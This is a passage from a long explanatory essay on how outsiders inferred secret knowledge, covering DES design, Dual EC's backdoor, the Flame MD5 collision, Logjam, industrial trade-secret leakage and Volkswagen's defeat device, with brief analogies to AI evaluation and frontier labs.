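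Coppersmith confirmed the inference shortly before the book went to press. He told Biham and Shamir that IBM's team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes and the shuffle to defeat it. When they asked whether it was the strongest attack the team had known, he refused to answer. He published the design rules in May 1994. IBM, which had called the method the "T attack", had decided after discussions with the NSA that publishing the rules would reveal the method and lose an American advantage over other countries in cryptography. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes what Walter Tuchman, another member of the team, told the writer Steven Levy. He said the government had told the team to mark its documents confidential, so they numbered each one and locked them in safes.

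Coppersmith had helped design the S-boxes and wanted to dispel the suspicion of a trapdoor, so his word alone would not be conclusive. But NBS had published the tables in 1975, so IBM could not have altered them afterwards to fit its story, and anyone could check them against his rules.

Outside researchers took about sixteen years, from 1974 to 1990, to rediscover the method. The NSA's lead may have been longer. Coppersmith doesn't say when the agency first learned of the method, but his mention of an existing American advantage suggests that the agency knew before IBM did.

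Once outsiders had the attack, they still had to learn how to design against it. Several researchers proposed S-boxes in which every output difference would be equally common, but Biham and Shamir found that about 2³⁰ pairs would break DES with such tables. A difference that affected only one S-box could disappear completely one time in sixteen, which IBM's rules had made impossible, and the attacker could use this repeatedly.

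### An attack the designers had not planned for

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis. It looks for a combination of input bits that agrees with a combination of output bits noticeably more or less than half the time. In the row of the S-box above, the XOR of the second and third input bits equals the XOR of the first, third and fourth output bits for 12 of the 16 inputs. An attacker can link such relations across the rounds to get an equation that connects the message, the encrypted text and some key bits, and that holds slightly more often than chance. With enough messages, the attacker can detect this bias.

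Matsui's first version of the attack needed about as many messages as Biham and Shamir's, but the attacker only had to know what the messages contained, not choose them. Later improvements reduced the number. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, linear cryptanalysis was the best analytical attack on the cipher as of 2008, requiring 2⁴³ known messages, or about nine trillion.

Coppersmith explains why the design resisted linear cryptanalysis less well. IBM had required that no single output bit be too close to a linear function of the input bits. It would have been better to require the same of every combination of output bits, such as the three in the example, but as far as he remembered, nobody had done so. The omission suggests that IBM's designers did not know about linear cryptanalysis in 1974. It is weaker evidence about the NSA's knowledge, because the DES tables reflect what the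 people who chose them knew, and the NSA had assisted with them only indirectly. The NSA could have known about the attack and said nothing.

### The price of a key

Diffie's suspicion about the key required no knowledge of the S-boxes. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and anyone who knew the price and speed of chips could estimate the cost of trying them all. Outsiders could therefore use public facts to estimate whether the NSA could afford to read DES messages, which was not public.

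Diffie first estimated that a key-search machine would cost $650 million and take a week. By the time he and Hellman published their paper in June 1977, they had reduced this to $20 million and about a day. According to Biham and Shamir's summary of the calculation, a purpose-built chip would test one key every microsecond, so a million chips would test a trillion keys per second and try every key in about 20 hours. Each solution would cost about $5,000.

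Other experts disagreed. In August 1976, the National Bureau of Standards had held a workshop on how to design such a machine. According to the Senate committee, Bureau officials said their existing equipment would take 17,000 years to search all the keys. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to complete the search. One scientist thought that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

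The argument remained theoretical for two decades. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research designed a key-search machine in detail, including its cabinets. It would have cost under a million dollars and found a key every three hours, and he remarked that a director at his company could have hidden the expense in a budget. In 1997 volunteers found a DES key in five months using computers connected over the internet, and in early 1998 another group found one in 39 days.

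The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then spent less than a year and under $250,000 building a machine to find DES keys. American officials had been defending policies that kept encryption weak by saying that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to decrypt one message. In July 1998 EFF's machine tested 88 billion keys per second and won a public contest by finding the key in 56 hours. EFF was somewhat lucky, since the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives the average time as four and a half days. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

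The predictions of the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s about the falling cost of such machines were less accurate than Dr. Dobb's Journal suggested when it called them "dead-on". For the same search speed, EFF paid about a seventh of what Diffie and Hellman had estimated, although computing had become far more than seven times cheaper. It also paid about nine times what Wiener had estimated five years earlier. EFF's machine may have been inefficient because it was a small group's first attempt, but the earlier estimates were probably also too low. A machine like Diffie and Hellman's would likely have cost the NSA more than $20 million in 1977.

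Diffie and Hellman were right on the main point, though. A wealthy government could break a 56-bit key long before a civil liberties group like EFF could. Diffie recognised the weakness when he first saw the proposal in 1975, but more than twenty years passed before anyone demonstrated it in public. EFF also published the complete designs of its machine so that others could check them or build their own. It called the machine the first *unclassified* hardware for cracking DES messages. EFF could not tell from its own success whether the NSA had built one earlier, or when.

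### What the Senate could settle

Unlike the academics, the Senate committee had access to the people involved and to classified material. Its staff began a study in late 1977, interviewed scientists and engineers inside and outside government, including at the NSA, NBS and IBM, and analysed more than 200 pages of documents. The study was classified, but the committee published a four-page summary in April 1978.

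The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. It found that IBM had invented the algorithm and made all the decisions about it. The NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough, and certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the final algorithm had no mathematical or statistical weaknesses. The committee said it could not settle the scientific argument about how long a key search would take, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

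The finding about the key was the most useful, because outsiders could see how long the key was but could not tell who had wanted it short. The committee established that the NSA had argued for the reduction, but could not say whether it had done so to read encrypted messages. The NSA had also recommended that the Federal Reserve use DES for transferring funds, which suggests it did not think criminals could soon break the cipher. But it might have expected that, for some years, no other organisation would have a machine large enough to break DES.

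Readers in 1978 had to take the committee's word on the S-boxes. The best evidence that the NSA had not sabotaged them was that they resisted a powerful attack, and publishing that evidence would have revealed the attack. Evaluators with privileged access to AI companies, such as METR at Anthropic, can face the same difficulty when they are not allowed to publish all the reasons for a conclusion. Biham and Shamir's work, which anyone could repeat, made the committee's conclusion credible fifteen years later, though it could not rule out an unknown kind of trapdoor. The main reason to think there was no trapdoor is that decades of effort have produced no better public attack.

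As far as the public could tell, the forecast of five to ten years also held up, since nobody openly recovered a DES key until 1997. But DES was still in use after the forecast period ended. EFF cited a December 1997 count that found it in 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products.

### An unexplained correction

The NSA set outsiders a similar puzzle with the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the government issued as a standard in 1993. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits. Finding two messages with the same fingerprint should be impractical, because a forger with such a pair could get someone to sign one and then substitute the other. In 1995 the government replaced the standard with a version the NSA had modified, now known as SHA-1. The NSA said the change corrected a flaw that made the function less secure, but did not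 say what the flaw was.

The change was tiny. SHA expands each block of sixteen 32-bit words to 80 words by XORing earlier words together. The new version also rotates each added word by one bit.

In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux found a reason for the rotation. In the original version, each bit in an expanded word depends only on bits in the same position in the block, so a difference stays in its position during the expansion, which lets an attacker control it. Chabaud and Joux introduced a small difference at one step and cancelled it over the next five. This differential method could find two messages with the same fingerprint in about 2⁶¹ operations, compared with about 2⁸⁰ for trying messages at random. The rotation mixes the bit positions, and their attack does not work on the revised function.

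Chabaud and Joux needed three years from the revision to find a flaw in the original SHA, compared with about sixteen years for the attack on DES. Differential cryptanalysis was already public by then, and the two versions of SHA differed only in one rotation, so they knew where to look. But the NSA did not publish its own analysis, so they could not tell whether they had found the flaw that had worried the agency or a different one that the rotation also fixed.

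## Secret code-breaking methods inferred from their traces

Outsiders need mathematics and a cost estimate to show that an agency could have broken a cipher. Showing that it did requires documents, a witness, or a trace that only the attack would have left. Cryptographers had very different amounts of this evidence when they investigated a random-number generator, a piece of spyware, and a common method of agreeing on encryption keys.

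### A generator with a hidden key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. A computer usually gathers a little true randomness and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can usually work out the keys. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, published a standard containing four generators. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the history of one of them, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and produced slightly biased numbers.

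Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added to give another point on the curve. Adding P to itself *s* times gives *s*P, which is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*P to *s*. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of *s*Q, then replaces *s* with the first coordinate of *s*P.

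For any such P and Q, there is some number *d* for which P = *d*Q. An attacker who knows *d* can recover *s*Q from the output and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, the result contains the generator's next secret number, and the attacker can predict all later output.

The same relation holds for ordinary numbers. Suppose Q is 5, P is 35 and the secret number is 12. The generator outputs 12 × 5 = 60, and its next secret number is 12 × 35 = 420. Someone who knows that *d* is 7 can multiply the output by 7 to get that next secret number. In this example, anyone could find *d* by dividing 35 by 5. Nobody can do the equivalent division on a large elliptic curve, but someone who picks *d* first can easily calculate one point from the other.

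Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this weakness at a conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, about half of which correspond to points on the curve. Shumow and Ferguson could not calculate *d* for the standard's own points, so they replaced Q with a point for which they knew the key. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state.

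They declined to accuse NIST of intentionally putting in a back door. They did not know where Q came from, so they could not say whether the designer knew *d*. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier (2007) went further and wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept Dual EC in the standard.

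Mathematics could not settle this disagreement. Because *d* was so difficult to calculate, outsiders could neither use the back door nor prove that anyone else knew *d*. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, think that without the documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, probably nobody outside the agency would ever have known that it did.

Two other outsiders, cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom, had found the weakness before Shumow and Ferguson. They knew of it by January 2005, and the company applied for a patent on ways to exploit and avoid it. The application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but it attracted little notice until December 2013.

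### What the documents added

In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE software. This resolved a puzzle that Koblitz and Menezes describe about why the agency would put a back door in a generator so slow that hardly anyone would choose it. RSA did not deny the payment, but said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' protection.

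Outsiders could have known earlier that people were using Dual EC. NIST's public list of validated products included dozens of commercial software libraries that contained the generator. Bernstein and colleagues say that cryptographers had considered Dual EC dead since 2007.

Emails released in 2014 show that in October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop, where Q had come from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is *d*, the number that opens the back door. He added that Q could have been generated differently, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Deriving Q from a scrambled random seed, for example, would have let anyone check that the designers had not started from *d*.

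In May 2014 Richard George, a former NSA technical director, offered an innocent explanation: the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had been happy for others to choose their own points. But products with other points could not get the government's certification. George also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in practice, and that nobody had. Bernstein and colleagues, with other researchers, had done so in a paper posted a month earlier. With substitute points, they broke a connection protected by one version of BSAFE in under three seconds on a 16-processor cluster, and one protected by another version in about an hour.

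In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Researchers who compared versions of the software found that Juniper had used Dual EC with its own Q, and that an intruder had replaced that Q in 2012. The new Q would have been of little use to anyone who did not know the matching *d*. An intruder could therefore take over the back door by changing one constant, without the NSA's key. Researchers could not identify the intruder from the altered code.

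### Flame and the missing certificate

In the Flame spyware, outsiders had the product of a secret attack. Security researchers discovered Flame in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East, especially Iran. It spread across local networks by posing as a Windows update, with a certificate that appeared to show Microsoft had approved the code.

The forgery exploited MD5, an older hash function that produces a 128-bit fingerprint. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 but had overlooked a licensing service that still used it. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one malicious, and got Microsoft to sign the harmless one. That signature was also valid for the malicious one, which is the only one of the two that ever surfaced.

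Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped invent an attack of this type, a chosen-prefix collision, in 2007. MD5 processes a file in blocks and updates a running 128-bit value after each. The attacker starts with two different files and tries many endings until the two running values have a difference that can be removed. The attacker then adds pairs of specially constructed blocks that remove the difference in stages, until the values are identical.

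In *Counter-cryptanalysis*, Stevens describes how to detect such an attack when one of the two files is missing. MD5 puts each block through 64 reversible steps. In the known attacks, the paired blocks differ in one of a few patterns, and at some point in the middle steps, the two calculations either match or differ only in the top bit of each of four numbers.

Stevens could therefore take a block from the malicious certificate, guess one of these patterns, and calculate the missing block and halfway state that it implied. He then ran the missing block's calculation backwards to its start and forwards to its end. If it ended on the same value as the surviving block's calculation, he had found the last pair of blocks in a collision. He listed 222 combinations to try, and a wrong one had a negligible chance of matching. On Flame's certificate, his program took 0.03 seconds to find four such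 blocks in a row.

He had expected to find his own published attack, but the blocks didn't fit it. They used the differences from the first public MD5 collision, which Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had presented in 2004. In one intermediate number, all 32 bits differed between the two calculations. The first and third blocks had the same pattern, as did the second and fourth. Neither of the two published ways of constructing such blocks would normally leave this pattern, so Flame's makers had evidently developed their own variant.

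The certificate was valid from February 2010. If that date is genuine, the attackers probably had the variant at least two years before anyone outside recognised it.

### Estimating the cost from one example

Stevens first estimated that a collision would probably take more than 2⁴⁴·³ MD5 calculations, or about 22 trillion. He assumed that the makers had fixed in advance the exact difference each block had to remove, and he called part of the estimate weak.

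In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens showed that this assumption was wrong. The first two blocks removed differences from one part of the running value while letting another part change mostly at random. The last two blocks then removed the differences left in that second part. Because the makers could accept many outcomes from the first two blocks, finding those blocks took less computation than Stevens had thought.

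If the makers designed the blocks to remove a wider range of differences, the initial search would be shorter but the blocks would take longer to find. Fillinger and Stevens simulated each block under different settings and added the work of the initial search. The most efficient combination needed about 107 trillion MD5 calculations, while the settings that best fitted the actual blocks needed about 690 trillion, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. A university group could do this in three days with about 560 cores, although the makers probably needed many attempts.

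The published attack needed only about 26 trillion calculations for the same number of blocks. The makers also only partly used a known shortcut that lets an attacker change certain bits without redoing earlier steps. The four blocks had 7, 13, 10 and 9 bits available for this, out of a possible 17 or 18. Four or five would be expected by chance.

These results made the attack look less impressive. CWI's announcement of the discovery quoted Stevens as saying the design had "required world-class cryptanalysis". Sotirov (2012), in *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, asked whether the makers had a much faster algorithm or a larger cluster of computers. Fillinger and Stevens found that the attack required significant expertise but showed no sign of superior techniques, which makes the larger cluster more likely.

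One of their reviewers suggested an upper limit on the makers' computing power, because with about 48,000 times as much computation the makers could have found a collision by general search and would not have needed a new attack. But they could also have avoided developing one by using Stevens's free software, available since 2009, so they may have had other reasons for using their own method, such as having already built it.

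Researchers also can't infer the makers' best attack from a single certificate. Fillinger and Stevens argue that the makers had no reason to hold back a better one, because nobody had publicly shown that a single file could reveal the attack used to create it. This makes concealment unlikely, but a team with a working attack might not have bothered to improve it. The certificate also did not identify its makers. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel.

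### What it would cost to break a 1024-bit prime

The key exchange discovered by Williamson and by Diffie and Hellman uses a large prime as its modulus. Many programs share the same few primes, because finding a suitable one takes some computing and sharing seemed harmless. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), a revised version of a 2015 paper, explains why sharing helps an eavesdropper.

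The number field sieve, the best known method of attack, does most of its computation using only the prime. It collects millions of relations between smaller numbers, solves them as a system of equations, and stores the results in a table. With this table, an attacker needs comparatively little extra computation to find the secret exponent in any exchange that uses that prime.

The researchers demonstrated this on 512-bit primes, which many web servers still accepted because of American export rules from the 1990s. After a week of computing on a prime, they could break a typical exchange that used it in 70 seconds. They also found a flaw, which they named Logjam, that let an attacker trick a browser into using one of these weak primes. The flaw affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites that supported encrypted connections.

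They could not test the attack on 1024-bit primes, which were far more common, so they estimated how much computing it would take. According to a standard formula, a 1024-bit prime takes about 1,220 times as much work as a 768-bit one. In 2015 nobody had publicly completed the 768-bit calculation. Another team completed it in 2016 with much less computing than the researchers had predicted, so the researchers lowered their estimates. The table gives the work in core-years, the work one processor core does in a year.

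| | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for a 768-bit prime | 36,500 core-years (estimated) | 4,900 core-years (measured in 2016) |
| Work for a 1024-bit prime | 45 million core-years | 6 million core-years |
| Machine to process one 1024-bit prime a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About $13 million |

The $13 million would pay for custom hardware, including about $8 million for three million chips to collect the relations. For the equations, the researchers started from a $94 million supercomputer that would take four years, so finishing in one year would cost just under $400 million. They divided that by 80 because earlier work had predicted that custom chips would cut the cost of a similar problem by that factor. They warn that estimates from the formula are often wrong by a factor of ten. The $13 million figure also assumes newer chips and software than the NSA would have had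 before 2013, when Snowden leaked its documents, so the agency would probably have paid more. Estimates of AI training compute have similar uncertainties.

Scans of the internet in early 2015 showed that an eavesdropper who processed a single prime could have decrypted connections to about 66% of servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that organisations use to connect offices and staff. The same prime would have exposed connections to 26% of servers for SSH, a system for remote logins. Processing a second prime would have exposed connections to 18% of the most popular encrypted websites.

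### Could the NSA do it, and did it?

The NSA could have afforded the attack even at the 2015 price. Leaked budgets put the American code-breaking programme that includes the agency at $10.5 billion in 2012. The 2013 request included investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" and raised two code-breaking budgets by more than $100 million each. Diffie and Hellman had used similar cost reasoning about DES, but they had no leaked documents to compare with their result.

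Adrian and colleagues also had documents, published by Der Spiegel, that described how the NSA decrypted VPN traffic just by listening. Its analysts needed both sides of the opening key exchange and any password the two ends had agreed in advance, and they sent the exchange to high-performance computers. An attack on the prime would have the same requirements. Malware on a router could steal its keys without a recording of the exchange, and an NSA document describes this as a separate technique.

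A predictable random-number generator such as Dual EC is another possible explanation, because it could also let an eavesdropper calculate the secret exponent from recorded traffic. But that attack would work only on products that used the generator, and the NSA's process seems to have worked on a wide range of VPNs.

In slides for their 2015 paper, also titled *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues call a 1024-bit break a "parsimonious explanation" for the NSA's large-scale decryption. In the 2019 version, they say that the leaks are consistent with such a break but that the explanation is "not dispositive". There is strong evidence that the NSA could have done it, but only suggestive evidence that it did, because nobody has published a document that names the method.

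### The NSA's advice on quantum computers

In August 2015 the NSA advised organisations that had not yet adopted its recommended elliptic-curve methods to spend little on adopting them and to prepare instead for encryption that could resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so the goal was uncontroversial. But the NSA had promoted elliptic curves for two decades, and the most commonly cited forecast gave even odds of a practical quantum computer within 15 years. The agency had also dropped a widely used 256-bit curve from its recommendations, keeping only a 384-bit one, while allowing RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

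Koblitz and Menezes examined rival explanations for this advice. They call their article non-academic, and some of their information comes from people they do not name. Koblitz was one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, so he had a stake in its reputation.

One theory was that the NSA could break elliptic curves. If it had a faster attack, whose work grew with the cube root of the number of points on the curve instead of the square root, that would explain why the agency had dropped the 256-bit curve. The 384-bit curve would then offer only the security people had expected from the 256-bit one. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that the NSA had, decades earlier, found a general method that nobody outside had rediscovered. They also argue that the agency would not knowingly recommend a weak system to American users, because Russian or Chinese mathematicians might find the same weakness.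 This second argument does not apply to Dual EC, because rivals would have needed the secret number as well as the mathematics.

Another theory was that the NSA could break RSA and wanted people to keep using it. This would fit the odd choice of key sizes, because 3,072-bit RSA is considerably weaker against known attacks than the 384-bit curve. Mathematicians had also made major advances in factoring, but none against well-chosen elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes consider this theory somewhat more plausible than a break of elliptic curves, but still speculative. They point out that people who had seen the Snowden documents reported no evidence in them that the NSA was ahead of outsiders on either problem. That report is compatible with the Logjam hypothesis, which requires a large budget but no better algorithm.

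Leaked budgets did help outsiders judge a third possibility, that the NSA knew a quantum computer was close. The agency's research on building one was part of a $79.7 million programme, a small sum for the NSA if it expected success soon. The Washington Post concluded from the documents that the NSA was no closer to building one than other researchers.

An NSA official told one company that the advice was meant mainly for government agencies that could not afford two upgrades. Koblitz and Menezes object that the NSA had addressed the advice to the public, and that a company's security budget this year has little to do with its budget in 15 years. They also consider whether the agency wanted to rush everyone into new systems that it could break, or to tempt Russia and China into wasting money on quantum computers. Either motive would explain a public announcement, but there is no direct evidence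 for either.

They reject carelessness as an explanation, arguing that the NSA discusses every sentence of such a statement and that it kept the substance when asked to clarify. Yet they also report that whoever prepared the statement consulted few of the agency's own experts and did not ask NIST, which weakens their first argument. They suggest the motive may have been political, since the Snowden leaks had damaged trust in the NSA and in the elliptic-curve methods it promoted. The lack of consultation fits that explanation, but an agency protecting a secret breakthrough might also have told as few people as possible.

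## Industrial secrets: what rivals learn and what the public learns

GCHQ and the NSA could keep a discovery secret for as long as they liked, but a manufacturer usually has to sell a product that contains its discovery, and competitors have the money and motive to take that product apart. When economists survey companies about how quickly rivals learn each other's secrets, the answer is usually within a few years. The public has sometimes waited decades to learn what a company knew about the harm its products caused.

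### Knowing and copying

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked. Rivals would typically have heard of a three-year project by its halfway point.

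A firm can know how a product works without being able to make it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, summarises a 1981 study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. He and his colleagues counted all the costs of imitation, from applied research to building a plant and starting to market the product. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and for about half of the products imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator spent. Fourteen of the products had no imitator yet, so the innovating firms supplied estimates for those.

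Imitating about one product in seven cost at least as much as inventing it. Mansfield found that in many of these cases the innovator had superior know-how from long experience with related products. Much know-how of this kind is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people have not written down. Patents did not reveal it, and competitors still imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

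Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked a larger group, 650 respondents in 130 industries, how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's major unpatented innovation well enough to affect the market. For new products, the typical answer was one to three years in 89 of the 129 industries with usable replies, and less than a year in another 25. Respondents in only two industries typically thought that timely duplication was impossible.

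*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to pass between firms, and finds longer lags than Mansfield did. The most common lag averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after another firm has learned of an idea, built on it and published the result, so the two sets of figures are compatible. Scientists get credit for publishing first, which probably helps explain why scientific ideas spread faster.

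### How rivals find out

Levin and colleagues also asked how well various methods of learning about a rival's technology worked, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
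| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent documents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Independent research scored highest, though it may look wasteful to work out what a competitor already knows. One manager told the researchers that such work could also help a firm's other projects.

The averages hide large differences between industries. In a group of 43 industries, personal contact was the best way to learn about new processes, and hiring the innovator's researchers scored 5.1. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains why engineers at competing firms talk to each other. Much of what they need is too specialised for anyone to have published, and working it out alone can be slow and expensive. Engineers who make similar products elsewhere are often the most likely to know it. Suppliers can also pass information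 between competitors, because they may sell the same machines or materials to several of them and see how each one uses them.

A competitor who buys a product can measure it and take it apart, but may learn little about the temperatures, sequence of steps or failed attempts behind it. So reverse engineering has the largest gap between products and processes in the table. Mansfield's *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* cites earlier economists who stressed that firms often struggle to find out what processes their rivals use. He gives DuPont's nylon as an example of an innovation that would have been extremely difficult to imitate legally.

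*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories. The survey asked managers what share of their innovations each form of protection had effectively protected. Secrecy ranked first for processes. For products, secrecy and lead time (getting to market early) tied at just over half of innovations, and patents ranked last.

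Managers rated secrecy about equally effective for products and processes, even though processes seem easier to hide. One likely reason is that they counted secrecy as effective if it protected a product until its launch, whereas a process can stay hidden for years after the product goes on sale. Processes also have less of an advantage once a rival decides to copy. Levin and colleagues found that products were only slightly cheaper and quicker to duplicate, and that this did not hold for major patented innovations.

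Firms appear to have relied on secrecy more in 1994 than in 1983. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries in 1994 with the same industries in Levin's 1983 survey. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in 24 of them in 1994, up from none in 1983. The two surveys' questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Nearly a quarter of the managers in 1994 said that having to disclose information was their main reason for not patenting their latest unpatented invention. One chemical company executive asked whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away."

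A frontier lab's product is its model, and its process is the training method. Customers can query the model but never see how it was trained. The time developers of open-weight models take to match a closed model therefore indicates how fast rivals can reconstruct the training method or find another that works as well.

### What the law allows

American law protects trade secrets against theft but not against discovery. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw, a division of Kewanee, made synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. It began research in 1949 and by 1966 had spent over a million dollars learning to grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Several employees who had signed nondisclosure agreements then left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by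 April 1970.

The trial court permanently barred the former employees and Bicron from using some of the secrets. An appeals court reversed because it thought Ohio's trade secret law conflicted with federal patent law. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the two did not conflict, partly because a trade secret gives weaker protection than a patent. A patent holder can stop someone who independently invents the same thing, but the owner of a trade secret can't. The Court named independent invention and reverse engineering as fair and honest means of discovery.

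Congress adopted the same rule in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The U.S. Code (2021) defines improper means of acquiring a secret to include bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

To stop a rival, a company must therefore show how the rival learned the secret. Bicron's speed suggested that it had used Harshaw's secrets, because people who already knew which steps worked could skip most of Harshaw's 17 years of work. But a newcomer may also be fast because it knows the goal is achievable. Historians face the same problem in deciding how much Soviet physicists worked out for themselves and how much came from spies.

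### Secrecy by government order

In World War II the American government closed most of these channels for thousands of inventions. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes a July 1940 law that let the Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all remaining orders at once, apart from those on nuclear patents.

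Such a bulk release gives researchers an unusually complete set of secrets, not just the ones that happened to leak. Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He then tracked how often the words appeared in the text of non-secret patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned. He found no sign that use of the words from secret patents was growing faster than use of the others before 1945, but in that year their use jumped and stayed higher.

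Gross concludes that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, and the timing supports him. The timing is weaker evidence that nobody else had the same ideas, because an American who independently made a secret invention and tried to patent it would probably have received a secrecy order too, keeping the rediscovery out of the public record. Other inventors might also have used different words for the same invention.

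Longer secrecy under the orders made some inventions less likely to be cited later. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents from each year with non-secret patents of the same type and year. Among applicants outside the government's wartime research programme, he found that secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive a later citation, relative to the non-secret patents. He found no such difference for the government's research contractors, who could ask for permission to share inventions with military suppliers.

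The difference came mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and it later faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, not as permanently forgotten ideas. Sales seem to have followed a similar pattern. About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in DuPont's product catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

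### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Rivals want to know how a product works, while regulators and the public may need to know what harm it does. The manufacturer may have good reason to hide that harm. In the Volkswagen case, outsiders could at least buy the cars.

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published sequence of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signs such as the speed, the duration of the drive and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease.

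The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected the American versions to prove it. It paid engineers at West Virginia University well under $100,000 to test three cars on the road. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them through cities, on motorways and in the hills. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on steep rural roads.

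The engineers also had the cars tested on rollers at a California state laboratory, where both Volkswagens met the standard. This made a simple fault unlikely, because a broken emission system would normally fail in the laboratory too. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the portable instruments or the difficulty of real driving. But the tests could not show why the Volkswagens behaved differently, and the engineers did not accuse the company of cheating.

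Regulators questioned Volkswagen about the results, and the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 Volkswagen began a recall to update the software. California tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that emissions on the road were still too high. Regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and on September 3, 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device, the legal term for such software. About 11 million cars worldwide contained it. The public learned of the excess emissions about five years after the first sales, and of the cause more than a year after that.

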